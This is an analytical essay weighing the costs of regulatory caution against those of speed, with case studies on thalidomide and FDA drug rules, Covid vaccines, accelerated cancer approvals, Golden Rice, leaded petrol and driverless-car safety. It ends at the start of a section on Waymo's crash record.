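The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in about 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth.

An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence poor and became more suspicious when British doctors reported nerve damage in adults. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey kept objecting until Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. By then the American company had given doctors more than two million tablets as experimental samples, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births. If American doctors had prescribed thalidomide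 as freely as West German doctors did, thousands of births would have been affected.

Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the law also required them to prove through well-controlled studies that it worked. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call this law the greater tragedy. They argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and has caused deaths for six decades by discouraging useful drugs.

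The critics are right that requiring proof of effectiveness didn't address the problem with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. But the same law also ended automatic approval and required doctors to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. Those changes did address how thalidomide reached American women, so the criticism applies mainly to the effectiveness rule.

### Peltzman's estimate and the drug lag

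New drugs became much rarer after 1962. The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 42 a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. This decline could have benefited patients if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if sellers had been misleading doctors, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned how well the drugs worked, and should have held up better once the FDA was screening out ineffective ones. He found little sign of this, and expert ratings of the drugs supported the same conclusion. He concluded that patients lost far more from going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and estimated the net harm as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

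Peltzman's method relies on doctors to notice when a drug doesn't work, which can be nearly impossible. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors encainide or flecainide, because these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. A doctor with thirty patients on the drugs would on average have seen two or three deaths instead of one, and could easily have put the difference down to bad luck.

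The FDA's review of older drugs also counts against Peltzman. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products sold before the 1962 law to be ineffective, though in some cases only because nobody had done a good study. If nearly a third of the old products could not meet the new standard, the market had not been removing ineffective drugs very well.

The fall in new drugs had other causes too. Economists comparing America with Britain found that during the 1960s new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law for most of the decade. On these figures, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of finding a drug, and something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest of the increase. Peltzman also counted a minor variation on an old drug the same as a breakthrough.

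By the mid-1970s critics were using the term "drug lag" for both the slowdown in new drugs and the extra years Americans waited for medicines that Europeans already had. According to the Cato Institute, development times had risen from a couple of years to most of a decade. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it. Safer drugs of the same type did save many lives, so Wardell was right about the harm caused by waiting, though Americans were better off without practolol itself.

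Part of the lag later disappeared without any change to the effectiveness rule. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. Congress also set deadlines for the reviews. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA typically took 322 days to review a drug, while its European counterpart took 366. Most drugs that both agencies approved reached Americans first. The fees did not shorten the trials, which take up most of a drug's development time.

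### How strict the test should be

A standard trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of making a useless drug look effective. Statisticians borrowed this figure from other fields, and it is the same whether the drug treats a rash or a fatal cancer. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the figure should be for each disease if the aim were to minimise harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the method.

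Half the patients in a trial get the drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The researchers turn the difference between the groups into a score, and the regulator approves the drug if the score reaches a threshold, λ. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a working one scores μ, which increases with the size of the trial. Luck spreads the scores around these averages in a bell curve. The model assumes that half of all candidates work and that the useless ones have side effects. The expected harm is then

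½ [N c₁ Φ(−λ) + n c₁] + ½ [N c₂ Φ(λ − μ) + n γ N c₂]

where N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number in each half of the trial, and Φ(x) is the chance that a bell-curve score falls below x. The harm per patient is c₁ for taking a useless drug and c₂ for missing a working one. The first bracket counts patients who take a useless drug after approval or during the trial. The second counts patients who miss a working drug, either because the regulator rejects it or because a larger trial takes longer. The constant γ, which the economists set at 0.00004, is the harm from that delay for each extra patient.

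For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is the point where raising it slightly would do as much harm as good:

λ = μ/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/μ

Montazerhodjat and Lo took their measures of harm from a national study of death and disability. On a scale where death counts as 1, they put the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, at 0.05. Missing a working drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as taking a useless one. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes μ about 2.83, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.6, which a useless drug would pass 27.9 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial is more than twice as large and the threshold is about 2.25, which a useless drug would pass 1.2 per cent of the time. The 2019 paper gives ranges of 23.9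 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

So one fixed standard can be much too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper, 20 warranted a looser test than 2.5 per cent, and the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer, warranted a tighter one. A general campaign to make the FDA either bolder or more cautious would therefore move the test in the wrong direction for some diseases.

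The prostate result is mostly an argument for larger trials, though. With 1,345 patients in each half of the trial, enough for a conventional trial to detect a working drug 90 per cent of the time, a useless prostate drug would pass 4.2 per cent of the time under the same formula. The regulator can be stricter only because a larger trial makes it less likely to reject a good drug by mistake.

The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the best pass rate for ineffective drugs in a trial of the same size would fall from about 28 per cent to 8.5 per cent. That is still more than three times the usual standard, so the conclusion still holds, though less strongly.

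A looser test would also attract worse candidates. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) treats a trial as a bet by a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and puts the cost of the final trials at $50 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, testing it pays only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. If the chance is 27.9 per cent, approval needs to be worth only about $180 million. Lawsuits and sceptical insurers would deter some companies, but a regulator that adopted the looser test could not expect half the candidates to still be effective.

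### How the Covid-19 vaccines came so quickly

Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 343 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in the United States. The first volunteer received an injection after 66 days. Early trials to check safety and find the right dose took another 133 days, and the main trial ran for 112 days before its first result. The company's application and the FDA's review took the last 32 days.

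Vaccine developers saved most of the time by overlapping steps that companies usually take in sequence. Moderna started its main trial before its second-stage trial had finished. Through Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the American government committed about $18 billion to Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and it paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Normally a company waits for good results before building a factory, because most candidates fail. Two of the six vaccines that the programme backed never received authorisation in the United States. Taxpayers lost money on those two, but building factories early did not increase the medical risk to patients.

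The companies still ran large randomised trials, Moderna's with about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer's with about 44,000. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received the placebo fell ill, compared with eight who received the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases. The FDA also required the companies to follow at least half the volunteers for two months after their second dose. Some of the speed was luck. Scientists had already worked on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in both vaccines, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases to compare.

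Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented in 185 countries, excluding China, up to December 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each country and ran it again without vaccines. Their estimate was 14.4 million using officially reported deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number. They assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many would have stayed at home for longer, so the vaccines may have saved fewer lives than estimated, though the longer isolation would also have done harm.

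The economics paper *Peltzman Revisited* counts the quick approval as an "unprecedented" net benefit and as evidence of what drug regulation normally costs. That is partly fair, since the FDA worked faster than usual. But public money made much of the speed possible, so the example supports spending on speed at least as well as it supports lower standards. Slow distribution also led to deaths. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had met the international target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its people by the end of 2021.

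The vaccines also did some harm that the trials had missed. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused rare blood clots in roughly 1 in 50,000 younger adults in Britain. A trial would have needed about 150,000 vaccinated volunteers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, so following 15,000 people for another two years would hardly have helped. Monitoring millions of patients after approval revealed the problem within weeks, and Britain offered younger people other vaccines.

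### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. An ordinary trial has to follow thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease by chance, while a challenge trial can get an answer from about a hundred volunteers in weeks. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for Covid-19, and the group 1Day Sooner later signed up more than 38,000 people willing to take part.

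Supporters argued that the risk to young, healthy adults was small and that society lets people take similar risks for others. At a death rate of 1 in 10,000, infecting a hundred volunteers gives about a 1 per cent chance that one of them dies. Donating a kidney is riskier for each donor and saves one person, whereas a vaccine that came a month sooner could save many thousands.

Opponents replied that in early 2020 nobody knew the long-term effects of the disease, so volunteers could not properly consent to them. Doctors also had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill. Results from healthy people in their twenties might not apply to the old, who most needed protection, and companies would still have to give the vaccine to thousands of people to check for side effects. A volunteer's death could also have damaged public trust in vaccines just when governments needed it.

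Britain ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial in March 2021, after it had begun vaccinating. Researchers deliberately exposed 36 adults aged 18 to 29 to the virus but did not test a vaccine. About half caught it and none became seriously ill, although some had a weaker sense of smell for months. This supports the claim that the risk was low, but the first infection came about five months after the government announced funding. At that pace, a team funded in March 2020 would have infected its first volunteer in August, after the main vaccine trials had begun. It would then have had to work out the right dose of virus.

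A challenge trial started during the pandemic would therefore probably have saved a few weeks at most, and factories could not have supplied many more doses by then. There is a stronger case for preparing challenge trials before an outbreak, and for using them on diseases that spread too slowly for ordinary trials. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine for travellers largely because it had protected volunteers who drank the bacteria.

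### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

In 1992, after the AIDS protests, the FDA created a route called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease once the drug improves a surrogate, an early measure such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown that patients lived longer in 27 of them and had found no survival benefit in 30. The effect on survival in the other 33 was still unknown. An earlier study, which *The therapeutic futility paradox* summarises, counted either longer survival or better quality of life as a benefit. Of 46 uses with more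 than five years of follow-up, 43 per cent had shown one.

Some of the drugs that failed may still help, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a survival benefit. But this switching doesn't justify the missing results. Naci and colleagues found that the FDA had granted regular approval to 51 of the 90 uses, and only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

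Early access nevertheless gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, an estimated 76,000 extra years of life. That is an average of about five months for each of the 179,000 people who took the drugs, but three uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain. The lymphoma drugs appear to have shortened lives slightly. Medicare paid about $263,000 on average for each year of life gained, with the figure at $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

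Patients would have lost tens of thousands of years of life if approval had waited for the final results, so abolishing accelerated approval would be a mistake. Finishing the confirmatory trials sooner could avoid most of the waste. For breast cancer, the uses that did not prolong life kept their provisional status for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for those that did. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when they had started before the accelerated approval. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require this early start.

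The most disputed accelerated approval was that of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because the drug seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the positive trial was good enough evidence, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three advisers resigned. Scans had shown swelling or bleeding in the brains of about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose, usually without symptoms. Biogen was asking $56,000 a year for the drug.

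Patient groups had campaigned hard for aducanumab, so the political pressure in this case favoured approval. Medicare refused to pay for it outside trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. The surrogate did have some value, since a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27 per cent in a trial of about 1,800 people and won regular approval in 2023. The idea behind aducanumab may well have been sound, but patients had no good evidence that this particular drug would help them.

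### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, tried to speed it up in several ways. In June 2025 he announced vouchers that would cut the review of favoured drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Twenty-two drugs received vouchers and the agency has approved 12, several at least eight months sooner than normal (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). They include the first gene therapy for inherited deafness. Critics suspected that companies won vouchers by meeting President Trump's demands, for instance on prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

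Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the vouchers, which the health department denies. Daraxonrasib, for pancreatic cancer, was one of the last voucher drugs approved. McGovern notes that its review took about as long as reviews of other breakthrough cancer drugs under the older fast routes, so those routes already worked well for at least one of the diseases where speed matters most. The voucher drugs have not been on sale long enough to show whether the short reviews missed anything. There is some reason to watch them, because Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

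In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced a larger change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The FDA would normally ask for one main trial instead of two, plus supporting evidence. They acknowledge that requiring two trials cuts the chance of approving an inert drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that biological evidence can now provide much of the assurance a second trial would, and that dropping that trial would save $30 million to $150 million and often years.

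Requiring two trials also means rejecting more good drugs, because each one has to succeed twice. Suppose each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time, and 500 of 1,000 candidates work. One trial would approve 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, while two would approve 405 good drugs and almost no useless ones. With those odds, requiring only one trial looks like an excellent trade, since it adds 45 good drugs and about 12 useless ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 worked, it would add nine good drugs and about 22 useless ones. The evidence supporting a single trial therefore has to be strong enough to keep out drugs that don't work.

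The FDA was already accepting single trials for most cancer drugs, and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one, according to BioPharma Dive. The new single-trial default matters most for common diseases such as diabetes, as AJMC notes. Under the threshold for diabetes in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, a useless drug would be approved 1.3 per cent of the time. That threshold is far looser than requiring two trials but about twice as strict as requiring one, so the reform may have replaced a rule that was too strict for diabetes with one that is slightly too lax.

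It is unclear whether the one-trial policy will last. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, reports that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that two of Makary and Prasad's other articles were not FDA policy. A company planning a five-year programme would therefore be taking a risk by relying on their one-trial article. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubted from the start that the change would bring the "surge" in drug development that Makary predicted.

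The FDA also has fewer reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering in November from the mass departures of 2025. Reviews sped up in the 1990s after the FDA hired more staff, so filling its open jobs might get drugs to patients sooner than another change to the rules would.

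## Golden Rice held back, leaded petrol let through

Companies have to apply before they can sell a new medicine, so economists can study hundreds of decisions at once. Most technologies leave no such record, and people who argue about caution choose their own examples. Accelerationists often cite Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that took two decades to reach farmers. Their critics prefer to cite leaded petrol, which went on sale in 1923 and was still on sale in one country in 2021. Both cases are failures, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

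### What Golden Rice is for

The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in their grains. In 1999 a team led by the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes that made the plant produce it in the grain too, which turned the rice yellow. They planned to give the seed to poor farmers for free.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five get too little vitamin A. The deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. It also weakens the immune system, so children die of infections they might otherwise survive.

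Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That was roughly right for the first version, if the child had no other source of the vitamin. Each gram contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene, so 3 kilograms contained 4,800 micrograms. At the usual conversion rate of twelve to one, the body would turn that into 400 micrograms of vitamin A, about what a small child needs. In 2005 scientists at Syngenta raised the beta-carotene content to as much as 35 micrograms per gram, which cuts the necessary amount of rice to about 140 grams. The variety the Philippines later approved contains much less beta-carotene than that maximum, and its developers expect it to meet up to half of a young child's vitamin A needs.

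### From the laboratory to the Supreme Court

The developers hoped to have commercial seed by 2002, but the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, did not apply for field trials of the final version until February 2017. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, objected within weeks. The government allowed field trials in May 2019, and PhilRice received the world's first permit for commercial planting of Golden Rice in July 2021. Farmers had grown only small amounts when the opponents went to court in October 2022.

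In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit. The judges found that the experts disagreed, but did not find that the rice was harmful. They held that under the precautionary principle, whoever wants to change the status quo must produce the evidence. They acknowledged a "comprehensive literature" showing that modified foods are safe, but weighed it against some "independent studies and anecdotes" from the other side. Under that standard, a few determined dissenters could block almost any new crop.

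The judges also found ordinary administrative failures. Officials had no system of their own to monitor whether the rice, or a modified eggplant in the same case, made anyone ill. The committee that endorsed one of the rice trials lacked the elected local official required by the rules when the trial permit was issued. PhilRice could fix the committee's membership for a new trial, but no developer can make every expert agree.

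The ruling at first stopped applications for all modified organisms. In August 2024 the court limited the ban to Golden Rice and the eggplant but upheld the rest of its decision, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice appealed. The Supreme Court was still considering the case in December 2025, and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that the government approved a different modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026.

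### How the Cartagena Protocol builds in precaution

Philippine biosafety rules draw on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms that governments adopted in 2000. Before sending modified seed to a country for the first time, an exporter must notify that country's government and supply information about the risks. The government can make the exporter pay for a risk assessment, and it should decide within 270 days. If it does not answer, the exporter may not treat its silence as consent, whereas American drug companies could do so before 1962.

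Articles 10 and 11 contain the precautionary rule that scientific uncertainty about how much an organism might damage biological diversity "shall not prevent" a country from refusing that organism. Article 10 covers seed and other organisms for release into the environment, and Article 11 covers grain for eating or processing.

These clauses allow a country to refuse a crop because of scientific uncertainty but do not require it to. They still favour refusal, because the risk assessment covers the crop's possible harms but does not have to estimate how many children will go without vitamin A if it is refused. The Philippines also extended the treaty's approach from imports to crops developed at home. In a 2019 book on Golden Rice, the science writer Ed Regis concluded that national rules of this kind had slowed the crop far more than Greenpeace's protests had.

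### How the 1.4 million lost life years come about

The agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated India's losses from the delay. They started from an earlier study's estimate that India was losing 2.3 million healthy life years annually to vitamin A deficiency, through early death and disability. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would eventually save about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9 per cent.

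The economists assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002 and discounted future benefits by 3 per cent a year. All the life years it would ever save then add up to about 5.57 million. Starting ten years later makes every benefit arrive ten years later, which multiplies the total by 0.744. The loss is therefore

5.57 million × (1 − 0.744) ≈ 1.42 million life years

Without discounting, the estimate is 2.04 million life years. Wesseler and Zilberman describe the life years as lost "over the past decade", but farmers would have taken time to adopt the rice, so many of the losses would come later. The figure is better understood as the eventual loss from starting ten years late.

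Wesseler and Zilberman also inferred a dollar value for the opposition. With each life year valued at $500, the rice was worth $2.76 billion to India, after subtracting about $20 million for publicity and breeding. A government that cared only about welfare would have approved it at once, unless it feared some further cost. If the government expected to learn after about ten years whether that fear was justified, and thought there was an even chance that it wasn't, waiting would be worth about $1.07 billion, because it might still introduce the rice later. Delay therefore makes sense only if the feared cost exceeds the difference between the two values, about $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years. They call this figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

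The method attributes any delay to the opposition, whatever caused it. If India had no suitable seed to plant, the formula would still give $199 million a year. Campaigners have made stronger claims. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the life years to support the claim in its title. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg noted that about eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during twelve years of delay and asked whether opponents were partly responsible. But that figure includes all deaths from the deficiency, and the rice would have prevented only some of them.

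Even if the benefits of planting Golden Rice were a hundred times smaller than Wesseler and Zilberman estimated, they would still exceed the costs of $20 million. That holds only if farmers have a variety worth growing.

### The breeding problems

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that Golden Rice was not ready for release. Newspapers blamed the delay on activists, who had wrecked a Philippine trial plot in 2013, but the other trials went ahead. In 2014 the crop's developer, the International Rice Research Institute, reported that it yielded less than the varieties local farmers already grew. Indian researchers found a likely reason in 2017. In the version breeders had been using, the new genes had landed inside one of the plant's own genes, leaving it stunted and pale. The institute had to switch to another version and breed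 it into local rice again.

Strict rules turned an ordinary breeding failure in Golden Rice into a very expensive one. Regulators approve one particular insertion of genes at a time, so developers have to choose one early and collect years of safety data on it. Conventional breeders can grow thousands of plants in open fields and discard the bad ones. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years.

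The blame for the delay can be roughly divided by date. Until 2005 the rice contained too little beta-carotene, which was nobody's fault. From 2005 to 2017 breeding problems and regulation both slowed it, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. The Philippine approval then took almost four and a half years, and by December 2025 the court's ban had lasted another 20 months. Caution therefore clearly accounts for up to six years of the delay, and for an unknown part of the twelve years before that. Wesseler and Zilberman were too optimistic about the technology in assuming that the rice could have been in Indian fields in 2002.

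Some of the need for Golden Rice also disappeared during the delay. Philippine surveys found vitamin A deficiency in about 40 per cent of young children in 2003 and 15 per cent in 2008, a fall probably due in large part to vitamin capsules and fortified food. The rate later rose again, which supports Wesseler and Zilberman's view that such programmes have not solved the problem.

### Leaded petrol

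In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it from igniting too early, which allowed more powerful and efficient cars. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, also opposed it.

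The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over several months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal harm and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government left most of that work to Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory was funded by the lead and car industries. For about forty years Kehoe maintained that anyone who wanted restrictions had to prove harm first, while his laboratory produced most of the evidence.

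Independent researchers eventually broke this monopoly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans had far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and in 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores. The Environmental Protection Agency had already ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in 1973. They sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. The last was Algeria, which stopped selling it for cars in July 2021.

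In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQs. They used national blood surveys from 1976 onwards, estimated earlier exposure from leaded petrol sales, and applied existing estimates of lead's effect on IQ. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each, and that those born in the late 1960s had lost an average of 5.9.

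If everyone in a population lost 5.9 IQ points, the average estimated loss, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3 to 5.4 per cent. The estimate is least certain for people born before the 1970s, because no survey measured the lead in their blood when they were small. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, but even if petrol caused only half of the loss, it would be one of the most harmful missed hazards on record. A ban in 1925 would have made engines somewhat less efficient for a while, but General Motors' own engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking.

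PhilRice had to prove that its rice was harmless, Henderson had to prove that exhaust fumes were harmful, and both lost because they could not. But there was more reason to worry about the petrol. Lead was a known poison and would reach everyone who breathed near a road, whereas people have always eaten beta-carotene in carrots and leafy vegetables. Officials could have been stricter with the petrol and more relaxed about the rice if they had given proper weight to what was already known.

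### The review of 88 supposed false alarms

The European Environment Agency included leaded petrol in the 2013 sequel to *Late lessons from early warnings*. The same volume opens its case studies with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner review the opposite mistake. They collected 88 cases that other writers, mostly critics of regulation, had presented as needless scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

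| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

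The other three genuine cases were restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. In the last two, officials did too much rather than forbidding anything, so only saccharin and food irradiation fit the accelerationist complaint that caution holds useful technology back.

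The review does show that critics of regulation have been careless, since their lists of imaginary dangers included second-hand smoke, acid rain and global warming. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and their method cannot establish this.

One problem is that they never count a case with disputed evidence as a false alarm, even though proof of harmlessness is extremely hard to obtain. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If 16 of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on all 16, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four.

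A restriction can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Radiation causes cancer, but Germany's closure of working reactors probably killed more people than it saved. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power among the cases where critics had overlooked other risks, such as waste, but they do not calculate whether the restrictions were worth it. They also argue that false alarms can encourage innovation, as when doubts about saccharin led companies to develop other sweeteners. But they do not consider what the same researchers might have invented otherwise.

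The main weakness of a review of alarms is that it covers only products that someone raised an alarm about. A company that expects to spend ten years seeking approval for a vitamin-rich cassava may never start developing it, and the review would miss that loss. In 2009, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett looked for such losses by tracking the development of genetically modified crops with better nutrition or other improved qualities. They found that new projects had slowed sharply since the late 1990s, around the time Europe stopped approving modified crops. Falling investment for other reasons could explain part of the slowdown.

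### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample of decisions has to be chosen before anyone knows how they turned out. Researchers could follow every modified crop that developers put forward in a given decade, or every new industrial chemical. Golden Rice would be one case among many. The Philippines has approved 225 genetic modifications for food, feed, processing or planting, and its farmers grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares, according to Manila Bulletin. Someone who knew only about Golden Rice would badly misjudge the country's policy. Judging fuel additives by leaded petrol, or sedatives by thalidomide, would be just as misleading.

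The sample would also have to include projects that companies abandoned before applying. Researchers could estimate how many there were by comparing countries with different rules. Both kinds of mistake would need the same standard of proof, and a disputed case would count partly as a false alarm and partly as a missed hazard, according to the evidence for each. *Late lessons* fails this test too, because its editors selected most of its cases for having ended badly.

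Finally, counting mistakes isn't enough, because their sizes differ. Suppose society loses 1,000 healthy life years to each of 20 false alarms, and loses 100,000 to a single missed hazard. Caution would lead to 20 times as many mistakes and still be the better policy. But one false alarm on the scale of Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate for India would reverse that result, so even a fair sample could mislead if it missed one enormous case.

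## Self-driving cars and how safe is safe enough

American companies must report every crash in which their driverless cars injure someone, so researchers can compare these cars with human drivers while politicians are still deciding where to allow them. Andreessen's manifesto, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), lists car crashes among the causes of death "that can be fixed with AI". Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, so if he is right, delay could lead to many deaths.

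### The case for releasing imperfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how waiting for safer driverless cars would affect road deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tried 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve and how much people would drive. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

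RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. If cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of American driving by 2060, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they reach 80 per cent of driving in 30 years instead of 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

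Early release saves more lives because the cars start spreading two decades sooner and are already very safe by the time most people use them. Hardly any of the difference comes from the years when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If such cars did a twentieth of all driving, they would prevent about 200 of 40,000 deaths a year.

The argument therefore depends on how the cars become safer. Kalra and Groves reasoned that driving software learns from experience, so a large fleet would meet more unusual situations and improve faster. Waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible. But this is an assumption, and Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users of the model supply the rates of adoption and improvement. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle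 start-up at the time, and said he had no influence on the work.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

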